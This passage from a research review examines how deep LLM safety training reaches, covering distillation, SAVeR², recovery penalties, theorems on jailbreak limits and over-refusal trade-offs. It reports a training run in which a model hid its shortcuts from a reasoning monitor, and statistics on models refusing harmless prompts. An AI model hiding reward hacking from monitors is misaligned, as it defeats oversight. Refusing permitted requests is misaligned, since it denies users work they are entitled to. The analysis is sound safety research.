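| On-policy distillation | 28.9% | 45.7% | 37.2 |

Here the frozen copy's text was about as good as fresh text and took much less compute. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), however, found that with matched data, on-policy distillation gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on fixed self-written examples, with a gain of 5.49 points on the same model, Qwen3-0.6B. The results may differ because *ThinkSafe* adjusted only a small set of added weights, which limits how far a model can move from the copy that wrote its data, while the other study adjusted all the weights.

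That study also found that on-policy distillation changed the model most near the early tokens that determine whether it complies, so training on a model's own states doesn't guarantee a change deep in the text. Ri and colleagues found that existing off-policy safety methods such as STAR-1 weakened the early signal that predicts refusal, lowering its AUROC by 0.11, while on-policy methods changed the models' reasoning in the opposite direction. Neither type of method consistently led to more deliberation that affected the outcome.

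*EOPSA* (2026) found that a teacher's corrections become unreliable once the student's text has gone wrong, probably because the teacher is also a language model and tends to continue whatever it is given. This violates DAgger's assumption that the expert knows what to do in any state the learner reaches. The useful signal was also concentrated, with 80% of the loss in about 8% of the tokens. Much of the rest concerned style, and training on it harmed general ability.

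### Rewarding the trace as well as the answer

Reinforcement learning needs only a judge that can recognise a good response, not a reliable expert. *SAVeR²* used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the judge when training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The judge itself responded safely to only 72.5% of harmful requests, but the model it graded reached 97.5%.

SAVeR² starts with brief supervised training on 100 examples and then uses reinforcement learning on responses that the model itself writes. In the main experiments, GPT-4o scores each response on four points: whether the trace assesses the request's safety, whether the trace and answer are free of harmful content, whether the trace and answer agree, and whether the answer offers something useful besides a refusal.

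To protect reasoning ability, each training step also includes problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. Let $g_s$ be the gradient for safety and $g_r$ the gradient for reasoning. If their inner product is negative, the two conflict, and the method keeps only the part of $g_s$ at right angles to $g_r$. With $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_s = (-2, 3)$, this leaves $(0, 3)$. The safety update then no longer works against reasoning, at least for small steps and for the kinds of problem in the batch. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 93.1% with this correction and 90.6% without it.

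The researchers compared SAVeR² with ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only whether the response was safe. On WildJailbreak, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave safe answers about equally often after either method, 98.4% of the time with SAVeR² and 99.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning. On a benchmark that also grades the reasoning, the model dealt with the risk correctly in 77.9% of its traces after SAVeR², compared with 27.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 24.6% before training. For the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, SAVeR² raised this share from 38.0% to 73.0%.

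Both versions were trained on the model's own text, so the gap must come from what the reward measured and from SAVeR²'s other additions. A model can visit unsafe reasoning states throughout training and learn little about them if the reward depends only on the answer. SAVeR² also reports that KL divergence from the original model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts, but, as explained earlier, this is weak evidence of deep safety. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, the researchers did not start the model from harmful reasoning.

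SAVeR² increased over-refusal. Before any safety training, the 7B model refused an average of 5% of harmless prompts across three tests. After SAVeR² training, it refused 48%, or 22% when the training data also included harmless prompts.

### When the model seldom goes wrong

Every method that learns from a model's own mistakes has fewer to learn from as it succeeds. One pass through Self-ReSET's 1,500 harmful prompts, with 16 responses each, produces 24,000 responses. If half contain unsafe reasoning, the store of 256 openings is always full. If one in 1,000 does, the whole pass produces only 24 unsafe responses, and the monitor will miss about a third of them. Training then relies mostly on ordinary prompts, where nearly all the responses earn the same reward, so the algorithm discards them.

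Other developers choose their prompts with this in mind. In one experiment, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt and dropped the prompt if all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe. SAVeR² selects prompts of medium difficulty for each model, and its training failed to converge with randomly selected prompts.

Fixed openings like RECAP's avoid this shortage. This suggests training on the model's own mistakes while they are common, then supplying flawed reasoning once they become rare. None of these studies tested that combination.

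Another option is to search for prompts that still make the model fail. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of Beam, a model released that year, did this in rounds. In each round they trained a model, generated prompts to make it give harmful answers or refuse harmless requests, and added the prompts that worked to the next round's data. They also included conversations in which earlier turns broke the rules, so that the model would learn to refuse from that point. As in DAgger, the model's current weaknesses determine what it trains on next. But separate models wrote and reworded the reasoning traces in the data, so the model did not train on its own reasoning about the prompts it failed on.

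## Can added data cover deep reasoning states, or are there hard limits?

No published theorem rules out covering deep reasoning states with added data. The firmest limits are the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, but they concern a learner with no labelled examples from deployment, so they don't apply to a developer who adds such examples. Other limits depend on assumptions about how training changes a model or how far an attacker can shift its output. In practice, developers mostly run into drawbacks of adding data, chiefly over-refusal.

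### What does recovery cost?

Young calculates what it would take to make a model recover from harmful text at any depth. The zero-gradient theorem applies to training that scores harm and penalises distance from the base model. Young's remedy adds a third term, which penalises the model for failing to recover:

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(1 - P_\theta(y_t \in R \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

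Here $Q$ is a distribution of harmful texts chosen by the developer, and $R$ is a set of tokens that suggest the model is turning to refusal, such as "Sorry". The penalty starts at strength $\mu$ and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each token, so its strength at position $t$ is $\beta = \mu\gamma^{t-1}$.

Let $p_0$ be the base model's probability of writing a recovery token at some point past the harm horizon, and $p$ the probability after ideal training. The penalty then simply adds $\beta$ to the log-odds:

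$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \beta.$$

Suppose that deep in a harmful text the base model would recover one time in a million, and the developer wants 90%. The log-odds have to rise from −13.8 to 2.2, so $\beta$ must be about 16. The KL divergence from the base model at that position is then

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{10^{-6}} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{1 - 10^{-6}} \approx 12.1 \text{ nats}.$$

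The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. Its last column gives the value of $\mu$ that leaves enough penalty at token 1,000 if $\gamma$ is 0.99.

| Base probability of recovery | $\beta$ needed to reach 90% | KL at that position | Starting strength $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 | 1.8 nats | 100,000 |
| 1% | 6.8 | 3.8 nats | 160,000 |
| 1 in 4,000 | 10.5 | 7.1 nats | 240,000 |
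| 1 in 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 12.1 nats | 370,000 |

The third row is probably closest to a real chat model. *Any-Depth Alignment* found that after 500 tokens of harmful text, the original Gemma-2-9B-IT refused within the next 50 tokens at most 1.3% of the time, or roughly one chance in 4,000 per token.

The enormous values of $\mu$ come from the discount. A factor of 0.99 halves the penalty every 69 tokens, so the starting strength would need to be a 45-digit number for the penalty to still be strong enough at token 10,000. Without a discount, a strength of 16 is enough at every depth. Young objects that the total KL divergence then grows without limit as texts get longer, since 1,000 positions at 12.1 nats each add up to 12,100 nats.

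No single response would incur that total, though. A model that recovers with probability 90% at each token usually leaves the harmful text at once, so it incurs the 12.1 nats about 1.1 times on average, or 13.5 nats in all. Responses that never enter such text add nothing, so if one response in 10,000 enters it, the average in normal use is about 0.001 nats per response.

Young points out in an appendix that the KL term averages over text the model writes itself, while the recovery term averages over $Q$. The effective penalty on a harmful text is therefore $\beta$ times the density ratio, which is how many times more common the text is in $Q$ than in the model's own writing. If the text is 10,000 times more common in $Q$, the starting strength in the last row falls from 370,000 to 37.

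So the downside is small if training can confine the change to harmful texts. But a real model uses the same weights for all texts, so some of the change may leak into harmless ones, and even a small leak can add up over a long trace. Suppose the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking off at each token of a harmless trace. Over 10,000 tokens, it would break off about 1% of the time. If training added 5 to the log-odds there, less than a third of the intended 16, it would break off 77% of the time.

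The guarantee also covers only texts that $Q$ can produce, so a developer still has to include the kinds of deep state that matter. It describes the ideal probabilities at each position, and Young leaves open whether a transformer of finite size could produce them for every harmful text. The examples of recovery tokens include "I", which also begins many sentences that are not refusals.

### Two theories with strong assumptions

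Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, ask how deep safety training has to reach. They treat the language model as a Markov chain, a system in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. This is valid in principle if each state is the entire text so far. They then assume that fine-tuning repeatedly adds a fixed matrix of changes to the transition probabilities, with the additions shrinking by a factor $\gamma$ each time.

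Their theorem says that a refusal state becomes almost impossible to leave, with at most a small probability $\delta$ of doing so, once the number of training steps $T$ satisfies

$$T > \frac{\ln(\delta(1-\gamma))}{\ln\gamma} - 1,$$

provided that the learning rate is high enough. In their example, the model stays in the refusal state 70% of the time before training. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula asks for 65 steps, and they choose a learning rate of 0.081.

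The example shows how loosely the theory fits. The additions raise the probability of staying from 70% to 77.3%, then to 83.9%, and past 100% at the sixth step. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers can leave the valid range and rescale them in their simulations. But if the probability reaches its ceiling after six steps, the requirement of 65 means little.

Although its name suggests depth, the theorem also doesn't account for the number of tokens before a refusal. Each refusal state has an index $r$, which the paper calls its safety depth, but the conditions depend only on that state's starting probabilities and the chosen matrix. A developer therefore can't use the formula to decide whether examples should extend to 500 tokens or 5,000.

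The theorem also assumes that a model never leaves a refusal once it has begun one, which is close to its conclusion. This assumption is false for some models. Lyu and colleagues got chat models to abandon refusals by inserting a little harmful text, and the agents in *BLINDSPOT* sometimes refused and later complied.

The accompanying experiments are small. Kao and colleagues trained three models of about 2 billion parameters or fewer on 100 harmful instructions and used a 1-billion-parameter model to grade the answers. Gemma 2B's average safety score was 0.35 without safety training, 0.42 with ordinary refusals, 0.46 with recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues, and 0.61 when the researchers rotated the phrases of each example so that the refusal appeared in every possible place. This is some evidence that varying where refusals occur improves safety, but the researchers did not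 thoroughly test whether the model remained useful.

They also suggest that several shallowly aligned models can substitute for a deeply aligned one. By their formula, a majority vote of 25 models that each fail less than about 20% of the time would fail less than 1% of the time, provided the models fail independently. If they were trained on similar data and all failed on the same requests, voting would leave the failure rate near 20%.

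Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, derive a limit on preventing harmful output at all. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as building a bomb, and a query, the wording around it. For a harmful concept there are $n$ possible answers, of which $|E_h|$ are harmful. The model is in the "harmful zone" if the harmful answers together have a probability of at least $p$. An attacker can change the wording, which shifts the model's distribution over answers by at most $\epsilon$. The theorem says that the attacker succeeds with probability at least

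$$1 - \gamma_s\big(1 - \Phi(a_\epsilon)\big), \qquad a_\epsilon \approx \frac{|E_h| - 1 - (n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)p(1-p)}} + \epsilon\sqrt{n-1},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how strongly training concentrates models in the safest region, compared with spreading them evenly over all possible distributions. (It is unrelated to the discount $\gamma$.)

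With 1,000 possible answers, 300 of them harmful, and a threshold of 10%, $a_\epsilon$ is about 21 even with no help from the attacker, and $1 - \Phi(21)$ is below $10^{-97}$. A jailbreak is therefore practically certain unless $\gamma_s$ is astronomically large.

But safety training can make $\gamma_s$ extremely large. Suppose training always produces a distribution that gives one particular refusal at least 91% of the probability, with all such distributions equally likely. Harmful answers then never have more than 9% of the probability in total. The set of these distributions is a copy of the full space shrunk to 9% of its width in each of 999 dimensions, so $\gamma_s$ is $0.09^{-999}$, or more than $10^{1000}$. The theorem's lower limit becomes negative and rules nothing out. An attacker who could add only half a percentage point of harmful probability would always fail.

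The theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", is therefore too strong. Su and colleagues state that the result holds only if training has not concentrated the model in an extremely safe region. They argue that training usually won't do this, because harmful answers vary far more than the safe ones people write for training. They also assume that safety training leaves harmful answers possible, which is true of any ordinary language model. A developer can't eliminate the risk, but the theorem doesn't rule out making it very small.

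The same paper proposes a change to preference training that may reduce how far the model has to move to learn recovery. Ordinary preference training penalises the model for moving away from what the original model would write in response to the harmful prompt. Su and colleagues instead penalise it for moving away from what the original model would write if the prompt began with a request to follow ethical standards. Averaged over 11 kinds of attack, this lowered the attack success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another, while a score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The remaining success rates show that this small change is far from solving the problem. If a safer reference of this kind raised the starting probability of recovery from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence in the table above would fall from 12.1 nats to 3.8.

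### Count features, not texts

No dataset can include more than a negligible share of the possible 10,000-token texts. This would be a hard limit only if a model had to learn the right response to each text separately. If the right response depended on ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the task is dangerous and whether the text gives a working procedure, there would be 1,024 combinations of features, however long the text was. The training data would then need to cover those combinations well enough for the model to learn how the features affect the response.

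*Any-Depth Alignment* gives evidence that a way of detecting harmful text learned from shallow states also works on deeper ones. The researchers took 30,000 conversations and cut each response off at 500 tokens. Every 25 tokens, they briefly inserted the tokens that open an assistant's turn, then recorded the model's internal activity. This gave 600,000 labelled states. A linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of the activity, learned to separate harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% accuracy on held-out conversations. It still worked at 2,500 tokens, five times as deep as any state it had trained on.

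The signal grew clearer with depth only at the inserted tokens, so a developer who looked only at the model's ordinary activity could wrongly conclude that the model no longer detected harm.

Refusal can also spread across topics, though not always appropriately. In *Safety for Whom?*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Their usual method of having the model write a refusal for each prompt failed on 19.88% of about 40,000 prompts. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%. After training on the completed data, the model refused 84.75% of harmful political requests, compared with 9.47% before. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general tests of harmfulness fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the refusal data came only from politics.

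However, the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts that look harmful rose from 2% to 74%. The model had apparently learned to respond to something like whether a prompt sounds sensitive, which many harmful and harmless prompts do. Filling the gaps in the harmful data did not teach it to tell them apart.

Training on pairs of similar prompts worked better. The researchers wrote a harmful and a harmless version of each request on the same subject. Adding these pairs to the training data cut refusals of the harmless prompts in held-out pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful prompts fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. For deep states, the equivalent would be two long traces that share most of their text, where a harmful purpose emerges in one and a harmless purpose in the other. Training on long harmful traces alone could teach the model to treat long technical reasoning as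 a reason to refuse.

### How existing defences trade safety for over-refusal

Ri and colleagues tested nine defences on the four reasoning models from their study of early decisions. Three work while the model is writing. SafePath, as used here, puts a short safety statement at the start of the trace, SafeRemind inserts reminders when the model seems about to settle on a decision, and a third method pauses at intervals for self-reflection. The other six retrain the model, including STAIR, which combines structured safety reasoning with preference optimisation.

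The table gives the attack success rate, then over-refusal, for three of the models and six of the defences. Both sets of prompts were deliberately difficult.

| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 47.3% / 38.5% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| SafePath | 68.2% / 13.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% / 11.0% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 21.3% / 49.2% |
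| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 35.8% / 45.3% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 40.8% / 40.8% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 55.4% / 53.4% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% | 47.5% / 38.8% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly trade off two kinds of error, answering harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. For a model that refuses at random, the two error rates add up to 100%, however often it refuses. Without a defence, GPT-OSS-20B's rates add up to 71.4%. After RAPO they add up to 111.5%, which is worse than chance, because the model refused 56.0% of the harmful prompts and 67.5% of the harmless ones.

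Qwen3-8B is a more favourable case. Its two rates add up to 92.9% without a defence and 69.7% after RAPO. The model may have become better at recognising harm, but the sum can also fall without any change in that ability if the model was far too willing to comply at first and then became less so. Two error rates per model aren't enough to tell which happened.

STAR-1 had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B, making the model much more compliant with both kinds of prompt. OpenAI had already trained this model to reason about safety policies, and the new examples may have displaced some of that training. Adding safety data therefore doesn't guarantee a safer model, even leaving aside reasoning depth.

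The measured rise in refusals of harmless prompts also depends heavily on which prompts are used. In ThinkSafe's own tests, the retrained Qwen3-8B refused 1.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 44.6% in the tests by Ri and colleagues. Before retraining, the model refused 0.4% and 6.0% respectively, so their prompts were clearly harder, although their version of the training may also have differed.

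The three methods that insert text were meant to make models reason more carefully about safety, but the traces contained fewer changes of direction that significantly affected the answer. Phi-4-Reasoning's traces averaged 0.14 such changes without a defence and between 0.01 and 0.05 with the inserted text. None of these tests started models from states deep in a harmful trace, so they measure the defences' drawbacks but not whether the defences would help in those states.

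### The risk of training on what the trace says

A developer might try to correct deep reasoning states by penalising unsafe sentences wherever they appear in a trace. The model could then learn to reason differently, or it could learn to stop writing down what it is doing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's approach to this and other risks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes data from a case of this kind, a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run did not contribute to any released model. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent.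 The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the view that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned.

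Taking shortcuts on a task is different from complying with a harmful request, and this was one small run. Still, the mechanism could apply to any reward that depends on the text of the trace. SAVeR² rewards traces for being free of harmful content, so it carries this risk. RECAP and Self-ReSET reward only the final answer, which puts less direct pressure on the trace's wording. But Self-ReSET depends on a monitor that reads the trace to find unsafe reasoning, and the monitor would miss reasoning that a model had learned to leave out.

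### Does the model already know?

Instead of covering deep states, one can assume that the model already recognises harm and prompt it to act on that knowledge. Some earlier results suggest that models do have this ability. A sample of 128 answers to requests that models usually fulfilled included refusals, and ten STAR-1 examples were enough to make a reasoning model refuse nearly every harmful request, along with many harmless ones.

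*Any-Depth Alignment* makes the strongest case. After a harmful opening of 100 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time. The inserted tokens raised its refusal rate above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. The model itself was unchanged, so it must already have been able to refuse at that depth.

The classifier was more reliable than this prompting. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B-IT refused 79% to 94% of the time when prompted with the inserted tokens, depending on the set of requests, while the classifier flagged at least 99.7%. It flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts that look harmful. The classifier still caught over 99% of harmful responses after 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction training, whereas 50 steps cut the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

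Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the text is. Checking a 10,000-token response every 100 tokens would add about 2.5 seconds. Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. If each check wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless text, and the errors were independent, about 10% of harmless responses of that length would trigger at least one alarm. The published false alarm rates come from ordinary benchmark answers, which are mostly much shorter.

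The classifier relies less on elicitation than it appears to, because it learned from 600,000 labelled states. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, and a user who runs an open-weight model can switch it off. Some harmful text may appear before the next check stops the response.

A larger gap for reasoning models is that the deep texts in these tests came from harmful answers, which usually state their harmful content openly. Harder cases include a trace that works through thousands of tokens of ordinary chemistry before its purpose becomes clear, and a trace that describes a danger to explain why the model should refuse.

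Ma and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to depth. Since a short span of text can determine the rest of a response, they train the model to state whether it will comply or refuse before it replies. The purpose of each training conversation is known in advance, so a simple rule can check the decision, and no model is needed to judge the reply.

The attacks in their tests spread a harmful request over several turns. The table shows the results for the original models, the same models with only the new instructions, and the models after training with the rule.

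| | Llama-3.1-8B: original | Instructions | Trained | Qwen3-8B: original | Instructions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, average of five tests | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% |
| Safe answers, attacks written by people | 38.0% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 46.9% | 75.2% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 10.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 14.8% | 26.4% |
| Over-refusal, XSB | 30.0% | 33.8% | 54.4% | 15.6% | 37.9% | 56.8% |

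Training improved safety much more than the instructions alone did, and scores on general knowledge and reasoning barely changed. But over-refusal at least doubled on XSTest and rose to more than half of the prompts on XSB, a second set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Ma and colleagues call this a modest drawback, which understates it. The trained models were also noticeably weaker against attacks written by people. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so the tests don't show how the models would fare against an attacker who reads each reply and adapts.

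An early decision has a more basic weakness in a long reasoning trace, because the model may not yet have worked out what the task is for. In Fu and colleagues' test, GPT-oss-120b needed high reasoning effort to respond safely to most of the harmful aims it had to infer from the longest texts. A decision made before that reasoning would have been poor, even if the model kept to it firmly.

A second decision just before the final answer could draw on the whole trace. For agents, *Any-Depth Alignment* suggests inserting the same tokens before each action, so that a check comes before the agent does anything it can't undo. The researchers have not yet tested this.
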